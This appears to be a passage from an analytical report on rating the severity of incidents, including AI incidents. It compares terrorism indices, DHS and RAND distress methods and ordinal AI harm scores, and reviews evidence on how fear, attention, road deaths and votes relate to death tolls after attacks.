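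Social amplification theory is hard to test because it can explain a large reaction to an event by saying that the stations amplified it, and a small one by saying that they weakened it. The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a correct level of concern and that the public has departed from it. Experts may know how many people an accident killed, but they can't always say how worried people should be about the next one, especially when the technology is new.

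The framework is more useful as a list of effects to look for. Somebody rating an accident could check whether people became ill with worry, moved away, lost business or stopped trusting the authorities, and try to measure each effect separately. They would still have to decide which later effects to attribute to the accident. The accident clearly caused the cost of an evacuation the following week. If electricity is more expensive ten years later, the accident may be part of the reason, but so may fuel prices, interest rates and the decisions of several governments.

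## The case for recording both

A casualty count misses nearly all the harm of an influence campaign, and a measure of public reaction can make a deadly bombing seem minor if few people hear about it. Some people therefore want to record both. One way is to combine them into a single number, which makes events easy to compare. Another is to rate psychological and social harm separately and report it beside the death toll.

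Data on deaths is much easier to find than data on distress, which is a practical problem for both approaches. People who build these measures often estimate distress from deaths, so the resulting measure can seem to cover both while mostly counting casualties twice.

### One number for terrorism

The Global Terrorism Index is a prominent example of a single number. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) gives a country 1 point for each attack, 3 for each death, and half a point for each injury and each hostage. The publisher chose these weights after consulting a panel of experts. It illustrates them with an invented country that had 21 attacks, 36 deaths, 53 injuries and 20 hostages in one year:

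(1 × 21) + (3 × 36) + (0.5 × 53) + (0.5 × 20) = 165.5

The report and Vision of Humanity's methodology page both give the answer as 166.5. The error is only in an example, and the weights are clear.

With these weights, one death counts as much as six injuries, or as three attacks that hurt nobody. Arce's estimate, which used disability weights, valued injuries much more highly, at about 0.4 of a life each. Each attack also gets a point even if it has no victims, which is the closest the yearly score comes to accounting for fear. But a bomb that fails to explode in an empty field gets the same point as one that fails in a crowded station.

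The index allows for lingering trauma by taking a weighted average of five years of scores. The current year has a weight of 16, and the previous four have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the invented country had no attacks in any other year, its average would be 165.5 × 16/31, or about 85, in the year of the attacks. It would then fall to about 43, 21, 11 and 5 in the next four years, and to zero the year after.

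This amounts to assuming that trauma halves every year in every country and disappears after five years. The Institute for Economics & Peace justifies the average with the example of the 2011 attacks in Norway, which it says affected the population for "many years". Under the current formula, those attacks would have stopped counting in 2016.

The scores for Oman, Jordan and Czechia each fell by exactly 0.645 points between 2024 and 2025, most likely because none of them had an attack in 2025 and the formula halved all three averages. People in the three countries may have recovered at very different speeds, but the index has no data that could show this.

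The final step converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 10. The scale is logarithmic because a few countries have far more terrorism than the rest. Pakistan's score for 2025 was 8.574, a little more than twice Australia's 3.732, but the published cut-offs between bands imply that Pakistan's figure before conversion was roughly 180 to 580 times Australia's.

The index is a reasonable summary of how much terrorism a country has had recently, but a weak measure of psychological effect.

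### Estimating distress from deaths, injuries and displacement

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported psychological harm separately from other harms when it compared 23 kinds of disaster, accident and attack. The public summary, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists six categories of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement from home, psychological distress and environmental damage. DHS kept the categories separate because it thought combining them was infeasible.

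According to DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), the department's experts chose to count "significant distress" as psychological harm, meaning distress serious enough to impair a person's daily life, whether or not it meets the criteria for a diagnosis. They rejected fear because almost everybody feels it during a disaster and it usually does no lasting harm. They also decided against counting only diagnosable disorders.

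They estimated the number of people in distress with a formula:

distress = F × (5 × deaths + injuries and illnesses + ½ × people displaced)

A displaced person is anyone forced to leave home for at least two days. F is a factor for the type of event, ranging from 1.0 for familiar events such as floods to 1.3 for the most unfamiliar, such as a biological attack. DHS rated results above 1 million as high, those between 50,000 and 1 million as moderate, and those below 50,000 as low. The last column of the table is calculated from DHS's displacement figures.

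| Event | Best estimate of distress | Level | Share due to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 78,000,000 | High | None |
| Hurricane | 260,000 | Moderate | Nearly all |
| Radioactive release from a reactor | 82,000 | Moderate | Nearly all |
| Earthquake | 27,000 | Low | About 55% |
| Toxic chemical release | 230 | Low | About 60% |

The reactor estimate is based on Three Mile Island, where DHS estimated that about 150,000 people were displaced. Multiplying half of that number by 1.1 gives roughly 82,000 people in distress. This clearly improves on a formula that uses only deaths.

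The pandemic estimate is much less convincing. DHS assumed that a quarter of about 307 million Americans, or 77 million people, would fall ill, and the formula counts each of them as one person in significant distress. Most people who catch flu recover without such distress. The formula also gives the same weight to a week in bed and a permanent disability, because both fall in the category for injuries and illnesses.

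The formula also fails when an event has no casualties and displaces nobody. DHS set no minimum number of casualties for some events so that they could qualify for their psychological impact alone. Any successful release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by terrorists qualified, even if it hurt no one. But if the attack also displaced nobody, its distress estimate would be 1.3 × 0 = 0.

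Some evidence supports the formula. Research on disasters suggests that losing a loved one causes the most distress, followed by injury and then displacement, and that the type of disaster matters less than researchers once thought. But that research was mostly on affected individuals, families and communities, so it provides little evidence about distant audiences, whose reactions were the main reason for measuring more than casualties. In the formula, the type of event can raise the estimate by at most 30 percent, so an attack that frightened a whole country would score little higher than a flood with the same victims.

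DHS acknowledged these weaknesses. Nobody had tested the weights, and the formula counts a family that evacuates for two days the same as one whose house is gone. It also leaves out how long distress lasts, although the experts thought four in five people would recover. The experts urged "extreme caution" with the results, and DHS noted that experts had greatly overestimated how many New Yorkers would suffer lasting distress after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

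### Counting reasons for fear

A later American method rates public reaction without using casualties at all. DHS asked RAND in 2016 to design a new way of comparing threats. Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018), in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, rate how far an event would make people lose confidence that the government can keep them safe. They found no existing way to measure this directly, so they count how many of four conditions apply:

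- The event is uncommon and poorly understood.
- It seems to strike people indiscriminately, and avoiding it would take extreme measures, such as moving house.
- People lack information about what is happening or how to avoid it.
- People may come to believe that the government can't respond effectively.

One condition gives a rating of low, two give medium, three give medium to high, and all four give high. If a condition applies only in some cases, the rating can be a range.

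The two methods can give the same event opposite ratings. Suppose a biological attack kills five people, makes 20 others ill and displaces nobody. The DHS formula gives 1.3 × (25 + 20), or about 59 people in distress, which is rated low because it is below 50,000. All four of RAND's conditions could easily apply, which would make its rating high.

RAND's rating seems closer to what most people would expect for such an attack. However, it would presumably be just as high if the attack killed 5,000, because the conditions describe the kind of event and not its size. These conditions are also reasons to expect fear, not evidence that anybody was afraid. An analyst who assumes that people fear unfamiliar events will rate those events highly even if people don't fear them.

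The method has trouble with slow harms too. DHS had excluded continuing problems, such as cancer and car accidents, because they have no distinct beginning and end. Willis and colleagues include some, such as drug trafficking and human trafficking. But when they tried to rate the average yearly effect on public confidence, every threat scored low, so they dropped that rating and kept only the rating for the worst single episode.

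Both methods were designed to compare possible future disasters, for which analysts have to predict the public's reaction. People who record AI incidents rate events that have already happened, so they could in principle survey the people affected. This would be better evidence than either method's prediction.

### How the choice of rule changes the ranking

People may want to combine an incident's ratings to rank it against other incidents. The table shows ratings for three invented incidents, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the results of three simple rules for combining them.

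| Incident | Physical | Psychological | Political | Privacy | Highest rating | Sum | Ratings of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 8 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | **3** |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | **12** | 2 |

Incident A is the most severe by highest rating, B by the number of ratings of at least 3, and C by the sum of the ratings. Only the rule changes between the columns, so a database could rank any of the three incidents first by its choice of rule.

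Scoring an incident by its highest rating ensures that an average can't hide a terrible harm of one kind. Willis and colleagues use this rule for disruption to government, taking the worst result across eight essential functions. Similarly, one listed harm is enough to make an incident serious under the EU AI Act. But the rule ignores all the other ratings. If A had also been rated 4 for psychological and political harm, its score would still be 5.

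The **count above a level** rule rewards breadth, but its result can depend heavily on the cut-off. If the table counted ratings of at least 4, B would drop from first place to last.

DHS assessed each kind of harm separately, taking account of how often an event was likely to happen, and classed events as high-risk overall if they were high in most categories. Among natural disasters and accidents, these were pandemic influenza and hurricanes. The pandemic ranked first for deaths, illness and distress, but DHS had calculated distress from the deaths and illnesses, so the distress ranking was not independent of the other two. Similarly, hurricanes scored for displacement and again for distress, which came almost entirely from displacement.

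A **weighted sum** uses all the ratings, but somebody has to choose the weights. If physical harm counts three times as much as each of the other harms, A scores 18, C 16 and B 12, so A moves from last place to first. A overtakes C once the weight exceeds about 2.3, so people who give physical harm double weight would disagree with people who give it triple weight about which incident was worst.

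Unweighted ratings have the same problem, because the list of categories then determines the weights. Splitting physical harm into three categories with the same ratings would have the same effect as tripling its weight. In a simple sum of the ten types of harm in the MIT tracker's June 2026 export, physical harm would have one-tenth of the weight, although nobody has argued that it should.

### Why sums of levels mislead

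Sums are also a problem because the levels are ordinal, so the steps between them may not be equal. Any five increasing numbers would carry the same information as 1 to 5. The next table uses a different set for the same three incidents.

| Numbers used for levels 1 to 5 | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | C |
| 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 202 | A |
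| 0, 1, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 24 | 20 | B |

The levels are in the same order in every row, but a different incident comes out on top in each. The first row seems natural only because people usually number levels that way. The second may be more realistic for physical harm, since the top levels of the MIT tracker's scale are far apart. If each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, adding the usual numbers amounts to multiplying the harms, which doesn't give their total.

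The highest rating and the count don't have this weakness, because changing the numbers doesn't change which rating is highest or how many reach a given level. Both still treat equal levels of different harms as equally bad, which is a value judgement that arithmetic can't settle.

The same difficulty can arise even when a method doesn't visibly add scores. Willis and colleagues rate a disruption to government by how many people it affects and how long it lasts, with three levels for each, and use a grid to combine the two into an overall rating. The grid gives the same result as numbering the levels 1 to 3 and adding the two numbers, with totals of 2 or 3 rated low, 4 medium, and 5 or 6 high.

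Suppose one disruption affects 150,000 people for 40 days, and another affects 5 million people for six days. The first is rated moderate for people affected and high for duration, so its overall rating is high. The second is rated high for people affected and low for duration, so its overall rating is medium. Yet the first causes 6 million person-days of disruption, and the second causes 30 million. A long disruption may be worse per day than a short one, but the grid contains no estimate of how much worse.

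### Ordinal methods for AI harms

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a way to rank types of AI harm that is meant to rely only on the order of severity levels. They used 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 for incidents from AIAAIC. Each recorded a type of harm and the group that suffered it. Vei and colleagues ranked nine groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to government (8) and the general public (9).

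In this application, "severity" depends on who was harmed, regardless of how badly. A user who died and a user who was briefly annoyed would both have a severity of 6. Vei and colleagues describe their ranking of groups as illustrative and say that others can replace it or rank incidents instead.

Their score for each type of harm is the area under a curve, which simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of levels

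A harm that fell equally on all nine groups would have an average rank of 5 and a score of 0.5. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. But political harm scored highest largely because it tends to affect the government and the general public, which they had already ranked highest.

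Averaging the ranks also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which the method was supposed to avoid. Suppose that, on a three-level scale, all the harms of one type are at level 2, while those of another type are split evenly between levels 1 and 3. Both types have an average rank of 2, so they get the same score. But they are equally severe only if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

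Vei and colleagues tested the method by swapping neighbouring groups in the order, up to five times. The resulting rankings of harms were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is reassuring about small disagreements over the order, but these swaps change it very little. When they allowed any order, the score for political harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing their original order would replace each score with 1 minus that score, moving political harm from first place to last.

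Giudici and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, try to avoid the problem with a Lorenz zonoid. This method extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is divided among a country's people. Here the five severity levels replace people and the number of incidents at each level replaces income, so the method measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels.

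The zonoid does this for the MIT tracker's ratings of direct, indirect and inferred harm at the same time:

1. Count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.
2. List every possible group of levels. There are 32, including the empty group.
3. For each group, work out what share of the levels it contains and what share of the incidents those levels hold, again separately for the three kinds of rating.
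4. Plot each group as a point and draw the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

The shape is larger when the incidents are concentrated at a few levels. Giudici and colleagues calculate two indices of this concentration, one from the distances between the levels' counts and the other from volumes.

These calculations require no assumption about the size of the steps between levels, but only because they ignore the order of the levels. The distance index would be the same whether every incident were rated 5 or every incident were rated 1, so it can't distinguish a database of trivial incidents from a database of catastrophes and does not measure severity.

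This and the many incidents rated 1 probably explain why the volume index ranks the ten types of harm in exactly the reverse order of their AIH scores for direct harm.

A simpler comparison needs only the order of the levels. One type of harm is more severe than another if a larger share of its incidents reaches level 2 or above, a larger share reaches level 3 or above, and so on up the scale. This holds whatever the size of the steps between levels. If the first type has a larger share at some levels and a smaller share at others, the ranking depends on the size of the steps, which ordinal ratings don't measure.

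### Keeping the ratings separate

The remaining option is to keep a separate rating for each kind of harm. A set of these ratings is called a severity profile. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended this approach to DHS for comparing terrorism with natural disasters. It thought the science of risk was not yet good enough to support a single number.

A profile still allows some comparisons. An incident rated 1, 3, 2 and 2 in the four categories used earlier would be no worse than C in any of them, so deciding which was more severe doesn't require weights. But a profile can't rank A, B and C, because each is worse than the other two in at least one category.

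Many people would find that frustrating. A regulator with time to investigate only one of the three incidents has to choose, and without an official rule its staff will probably apply their own weights, which nobody else can see. DHS left its readers to judge the six kinds of harm for themselves, but it also published its list of events that were high in most of them. A better compromise might be to publish the profile together with any combined score and the rule behind it, so that people who prefer different weights can recalculate the ranking.

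The profile would be even more useful if it included the original figures, such as the number of people killed, diagnosed with an illness or driven from their homes. Readers could convert those figures into levels themselves, but they couldn't recover the figures if the profile gave only levels.

An incident record should also distinguish between a harm that did not happen and one that nobody measured. DHS had too little information to estimate distress from cyberattacks, so it rightly marked those entries as not available. A zero would have implied that cyberattacks cause no distress. Most AI incidents will have many such gaps for psychological harm. Adding all harms into one score means treating each gap as zero or guessing a value, while a profile that lists harms separately can leave the gap blank.

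## Whether fear and political effect follow the death count

A casualty count can stand in for an attack's wider effects only if deadlier attacks have larger effects and attacks with similar death tolls have similar effects. Few studies can test this, because it requires measuring the effects of several attacks in the same way. Most research examines a single attack, usually that of 11 September 2001, so it can show how large the effect was but not whether fewer deaths would have had a smaller effect.

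### Attention and well-being

The Dutch poll couldn't separate the effect of Theo van Gogh's murder from that of the London bombings. Nussio, Böhmelt and Bove (2021), in *Do Terrorists Get the Attention They Want?*, avoid most of this problem. They looked for deadly attacks that happened while Eurobarometer interviews were under way, then compared people interviewed in the three days before each attack with those interviewed in the three days after. As in the Dutch poll, they measured whether people named terrorism as one of the two most important issues facing their country.

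They found five suitable attacks between 2013 and 2019, all by Islamists, and had 83,769 respondents in 32 countries.

| Attack | Deaths | Rise in the attacked country (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2015 | 137 | More than 35 |
| Manchester, 2017 | 23 | Roughly 10 to 20 |
| Carcassonne, 2018 | 5 | 19 |
| Utrecht, 2019 | 3 | 11 |
| London, 2013 | 1 | 13 |

Paris, the deadliest attack, had the largest effect, but it had 137 times as many deaths as London and less than three times the rise in attention. Among the smaller attacks, the effect did not always rise with the death count. London, with one death, had a slightly larger effect than Utrecht, with three.

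The death toll mattered more outside the attacked country. For Europe as a whole, Nussio and colleagues estimate a rise of about 4 to 5 points after the deadliest attack and little or nothing after an attack that killed one person. Within the attacked country, a single death seems to be enough to draw attention. These estimates come from only five attacks, which is too few to be confident about the pattern, and all five killed someone, so the effect of an attack without deaths remains unknown. Earlier research suggests that the extra attention may last only a few days.

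Akay, Bargain and Elsayed (2018), in *Everybody's a Victim?*, have far more attacks to work with. They matched about 750,000 interviews from household surveys in Australia, Britain, Germany, Russia, Switzerland and the United States with the number of people terrorists had killed anywhere in the world on the previous day. Their data cover 1994 to 2013 and about 70,000 attacks. On a scale of life satisfaction from 0 to 10, their main estimate is

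change in life satisfaction = −0.0076 × ln(deaths + 1)

A day with 100 deaths would therefore lower satisfaction by about 0.035 points, and a day with 1,000 deaths by about 0.053, or about one and a half times as much.

Some of this flattening comes from using the logarithm. Akay and colleagues also repeated the analysis without it, dividing days into four groups by the number of deaths. Compared with the least deadly days, satisfaction was about 0.011 points lower in each of the two middle groups and 0.027 points lower in the deadliest. Well-being therefore seems to fall with deaths mainly when the toll is unusually high. The number of attacks predicted satisfaction about as well as the number of deaths did.

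These effects are tiny, although the paper values them at 6 to 17 percent of national income. The value is so large mainly because doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by only about 0.06 points in the same data, so offsetting even a very small loss of satisfaction would take a large increase in income.

The evidence comes overwhelmingly from rich countries that terrorists seldom attack. Vision of Humanity notes that sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had 94 percent of terrorism deaths in 2023, while research on psychological effects focuses on the West. In a country with an attack every week, one more death might draw much less attention than it did in London.

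### Illness and distress after 11 September

The attacks of 11 September killed about 3,000 people and led to an unusual number of surveys. For *A National Survey of Stress Reactions* (2001), Schuster, Stein and colleagues telephoned 560 adults across the United States three to five days after the attacks. *Psychological sequelae of the September 11 terrorist attacks in New York City* (2002) reports interviews with 1,008 adults in Manhattan south of 110th Street, five to eight weeks after the attacks. *Trends of Probable Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in New York City* (2003), by Galea, Vlahov and colleagues, adds two more rounds with new samples from the same area. *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* (2002) followed people outside New York City through online surveys, and *A Survey of New Yorkers After the Sept. 11, 2001, Terrorist Attacks* reports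 in-person interviews with 1,009 adults throughout Manhattan.

| People surveyed | Time after the attacks | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 3–5 days | At least one substantial symptom of stress | 44% |
| Manhattan south of 110th Street | About 1 month | Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 7.5% |
| US outside New York City | 2 months | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 17% |
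| All of Manhattan | 3–6 months | One severe emotional symptom, or two milder ones | 56.3% |
| Manhattan south of 110th Street | 4 months | Probable PTSD | 1.7% |
| Manhattan south of 110th Street | 6 months | Probable PTSD | 0.6% |
| US outside New York City | 6 months | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress | 5.8% |

Someone could quote this table accurately to argue either that the attacks harmed more than half of Manhattan or that they harmed hardly anyone there. At six months, the share for the rest of the country is almost ten times the share for lower Manhattan, although people elsewhere were presumably not ten times as likely to be ill as people who lived near the ruins. The national survey counted symptoms, while Galea and colleagues required the combination of symptoms that suggests a diagnosis. The psychological effects of two attacks can therefore be compared only if researchers used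 the same questions at about the same time after each.

As with depression, the number of PTSD cases depends on the period the questions cover. Six months after the attacks, 1.5 percent of adults in New York City had probable PTSD, which Galea and colleagues convert to about 91,000 people. But 7.4 percent had met the criteria at some point since the attacks, which would be about 450,000 people. These figures amount to about 30 and 160 cases for each person killed. *Psychological reactions to terrorist attacks* (Schlenger, Caddell and colleagues, 2002) estimated that more than half a million people in the wider metropolitan area may have developed PTSD.

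People closer to the deaths had a higher risk of PTSD. In the first survey of Manhattan, the rate was 20 percent among those living near the World Trade Center. Across the city, 13.9 percent of people who had lost a friend or relative developed the disorder at some point, compared with 6.2 percent of everybody else. But the second group was so much larger that, by these figures, about 70 percent of the people who developed PTSD had not lost a friend or relative. A measure limited to victims and the bereaved would have missed most of the cases.

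Most of these cases were brief. The fall in lower Manhattan from 7.5 to 0.6 percent in under a year is far too large to be due to chance, although only about 60 percent of the people contacted cooperated, and those who refused may have been doing worse. Distress fell in the rest of the country too. Stein, Elliott and colleagues (2004), in *A National Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Consequences*, called 395 of Schuster's 560 respondents again in November. Sixteen percent of adults had substantial symptoms in both surveys. Of these adults, about two-thirds said they were accomplishing less at work, and a quarter were avoiding public gatherings.

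Recovery was much slower among people who had been at the scene. The World Trade Center Health Registry follows people who lived, worked or happened to be near the towers. According to *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors*, the rate of PTSD among passers-by rose from 19.3 percent in 2003–04 to 23.2 percent in 2006–07, and the rates for local residents and office workers rose by about three points. *Anxiety, Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder after Terrorist Attacks* reports that 14.2 percent of 36,897 people in the registry had PTSD in 2015–16. People who were still unwell may have been more willing to stay in touch with the registry, which would inflate these rates, but probably not enough to explain the contrast with the general public.

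Casualty counts are a better proxy for lasting illness than for early distress. People still ill years later are disproportionately those who were in danger, and an attack that injures more people usually endangers more. Early distress also affects people who were never in danger, and their number depends on who hears about the attack.

### Distress at a distance after the Boston Marathon bombing

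The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people, about a thousandth of the number killed on 11 September 2001. Two to four weeks after the bombing, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the country (*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, 2014). Only 4.5 percent met the criteria for high acute stress, and people in Boston were no more likely to meet them than people elsewhere.

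Hours spent following news coverage predicted stress better than direct exposure to the bombing did. On a symptom scale where the average score was 43, people who followed the coverage for at least six hours a day in the first week scored about 16 points higher than those who followed it for less than an hour and a half a day. People with direct exposure scored about 6 points higher than people without it.

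The comparison doesn't show that watching a bombing on television is worse than being there. Holman and colleagues also counted people as directly exposed if somebody close to them had been at the site, and most of the directly exposed group qualified this way. Only about 53 of the 4,675 participants had been at or near the site themselves, too few for the study to show much about them.

The effect of the coverage is also uncertain, because anxious people may watch more news. Silver told The Conversation that the findings were not causal. But the team had records of most participants' mental health and television habits from before the bombing, and adjusting for these made little difference. After the Paris attacks of 2015, *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* found a similar pattern among 1,760 people in France. Those who watched more than four hours a day had an average symptom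 score of 22.3, compared with 15.1 for those who watched less than two.

If coverage causes distress, two attacks with the same death toll will have different effects when one gets more airtime. Official reactions could have a similar influence. Peleg and Shenhar (2014) argue in *Did the U.S. Response to the Marathon Bombings Help or Harm Security?* that the scale of the response in Boston, with thousands of troops and house-to-house searches, may have done more harm than good. Holman and colleagues found no link between acute stress and being in the area that the police locked down, which is some evidence against this, at least for mental health.

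### Deaths on the road

Fear can also kill people who were nowhere near an attack. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) argues that many Americans drove instead of flying after 11 September, and that some of them died because driving is more dangerous. Air travel fell by 12 to 20 percent in the last three months of 2001, compared with a year earlier. Over the same period, miles driven on rural interstate highways rose by 5.2 percent, after rising by about 1 percent earlier in the year.

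To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the early months of 2001 had been slightly above average. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline predicted. With 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to

1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 deaths

This is about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes, but only about half the attack's total death toll.

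Other researchers have reached very different figures. For the last three months of 2001, Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 extra road deaths, while projecting the trend from the first eight months of the year gives 1,018. A statistical analysis of the same three months found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths, but it did find a rise in deaths in the Northeast. Critics replied that its test of miles driven used too few data points to detect an increase. Another estimate, covering a longer period, attributes up to 2,300 road deaths to the attacks.

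The cause is also disputed. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that the design of Gigerenzer's earlier analysis was unsuitable for testing the hypothesis. Its title describes a possible "ecological fallacy", or drawing conclusions about individuals from population figures. National totals can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that these were the same people. Some travellers may also have avoided flying because of the new security queues. Deaths per mile driven rose too, so extra driving can't be the whole explanation. Stress may have made people drive worse.

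The September 11 attacks likely led to extra road deaths, probably hundreds and possibly more than a thousand. That number would be very hard to predict from the death toll of the attacks themselves. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests the response differed because Spain had better public transport, less of a car culture and long experience of terrorism. Within the United States, driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per person, and nearness to New York mattered less.

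The best evidence that behaviour depends on the death count comes from Israel, where frequent terrorist attacks let researchers compare large ones with small ones. Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein studied 63 attacks over 18 months in 2001 and 2002. The Princeton Weekly Bulletin article *Study offers insight into social impacts of terror attacks* (2005) reports that fatal road accidents rose by 35 percent on the third day after an attack, and by 69 percent if the attack had killed at least ten people. Their later paper, *Societal responses to continued endemic terror* (2010), found that the response persisted several years into the violence.

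The pattern is odd, however, because Stecklov and Goldstein saw the rise only on the third day, and serious but non-fatal accidents didn't increase. They suggested that some of the crashes might be suicides. The numbers are small in any case. If a country normally had one fatal accident a day, a 35 percent rise on a single day would mean about one extra fatal accident for every three attacks.

Suicide statistics from other countries show no consistent effect. *Can we expect an increased suicide rate due to Covid-19?* reviews studies of the months after the 11 September attacks, in which suicides fell in Britain, suicidal behaviour rose in the Netherlands, and the overall American rate stayed about the same. Suicides fell briefly after the London bombings of 2005.

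### Attacks that killed few people

On 20 March 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Twelve people died in the immediate aftermath, and more than 5,000 sought medical attention. Doctors judged 984 of them moderately poisoned and 54 severely poisoned. About five people sought care for each one who was moderately or severely poisoned.

Many of the other 4,000 were probably frightened but unharmed, but some had been poisoned too, since a mild dose of sarin can cause dim vision and headaches. Accounts of the attack sometimes treat the whole group as unharmed. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on how much fear multiplied the number of patients.

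The sect had also released sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier, killing seven people and exposing about 600. The Tokyo attack killed fewer than twice as many people, but more than eight times as many needed at least an examination. Much of this difference is due to rush-hour crowding on the subway. A hospital that had planned for patients in proportion to deaths would have been badly unprepared.

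Some of the harm from the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack has lasted for decades. *Psycho-physiological effects of the terrorist sarin attack on the Tokyo subway system* found that patients at one Tokyo hospital still had physical and psychological symptoms after five years. Thirty years after the attack, about a quarter of the victims who answered a support group's survey probably still had PTSD, according to Japan Today's *Victims of 1995 Aum sarin attack struggling with PTSD, survey shows*. Victims who are still unwell have more reason to answer the survey, so the rate among all victims may be lower. The death count has also changed over the years, and Japan Today puts it at 14, with more than 6,000 injured.

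Anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and a Senate office building closed for three months. The attack caused few casualties but disrupted the postal service and parts of the government.

It is harder to say how much fear the letters caused, because they arrived within weeks of 11 September. *Mental Health in New York City After the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (2002) lists the anthrax, new warnings and a worsening economy among the events that kept the earlier attacks in the public's mind. The surveys from that autumn therefore probably include some distress about the letters. Nobody can now separate it from distress about the attacks, and a severity score for either event would have to divide the total between them somehow.

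### Attacks that killed nobody

Pickard and colleagues found that living near an attack in Britain slightly lowered life satisfaction, even though most of the attacks in their data killed nobody. This suggests that casualties are a poor proxy for an attack's psychosocial impact. But their estimate pools deadly and non-deadly attacks, and the deadly ones may account for much of the effect.

Experiments can separate the effects of an attack from the effects of deaths, because researchers decide whether anybody dies in the scenario. In *Cyberterrorism*, Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi (2017) exposed Israelis to simulated cyberattacks. Some attacks killed and injured people, while others caused only financial loss. Both kinds increased stress, anxiety, perceived risk and support for government surveillance of the internet.

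In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) found a different result for retaliation. They showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of attacks and asked whether their country should strike back. Only the deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation, and they seemed to do so more by making people angry than by making them afraid.

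Together, the experiments suggest that a non-lethal attack can frighten people about as much as a lethal one without making them want a military response. This is the most direct evidence that some effects depend on deaths more than others do. However, participants knew or could guess that the attacks were not happening to them, and researchers asked for their reactions within minutes. Alarm at a real non-lethal attack might disappear as soon as people learned that nobody was hurt.

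### Votes, governments and attitudes

Political effects are more clearly related to deaths, at least on average. In *Terrorism and Electoral Accountability*, Gassebner, Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2008) examined more than 800 elections in 115 countries between 1968 and 2002. Governments were more likely to change after terrorism, especially after more severe attacks. This is a correlation across very different countries, and unstable governments may both attract more terrorism and lose office more often, although that alone would not obviously explain why the link was stronger for deadlier attacks.

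Studies of single elections are better at establishing the cause. Three days after the Madrid train bombings, Spanish voters removed the governing party. José Montalvo compared votes cast in Spain with those of Spaniards living abroad, who had voted before the bombings, and concluded that the attack had a large effect on the result. But the government had initially blamed the Basque group ETA for an attack by Islamists. Some voters may have been punishing it for that, so the same death toll might have had much less effect if the government had responded more honestly.

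In Israel, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that a deadly attack in the three months before an election raised right-wing parties' vote share in that locality by about 1.35 percentage points. A shift of that size would decide only a close election, so whether an attack changes who governs depends heavily on how close the race already was, which is unrelated to how many people the attack killed.

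Amélie Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023), combines more than 300 studies with over 400,000 respondents. On average, terrorism is followed by more hostility towards outsiders, more conservative views and more support for the government, but the effects are small and vary widely between studies. Akay and colleagues found that people in Germany, Switzerland and the United States became more likely to intend to vote for conservative parties when global terrorism intensified. The groups whose life satisfaction fell most also shifted most towards these parties, which suggests that distress and political change are connected.

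It is reasonable to expect a larger political reaction to a deadlier attack, but the death count is a poor basis for estimating how large the reaction was in a particular case. A bombing a few days before a close election could have completely different political effects from an identical bombing, with the same number of casualties, a year later.

### What anyone can measure within weeks

Someone scoring an incident a month later will usually know the death toll to within a few people. Some other effects take months or years to measure, including lasting illness and changes of government, both of which seem to rise with the death toll.

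| Effect | Does it rise with deaths? | Earliest useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Yes, but far less than in proportion | Days, if a survey is already running |
| People seeking medical care | Only loosely | Days |
| Early distress | Unclear, because few surveys use the same measure | Days to weeks |
| Support for retaliation | Yes, in experiments | Weeks |
| Lasting illness | Probably, because more people were in danger | Months to years |
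| Extra road deaths | Yes in Israel, but not between the US and Spain | A year or more |
| Change of government | Yes, on average | The next election |

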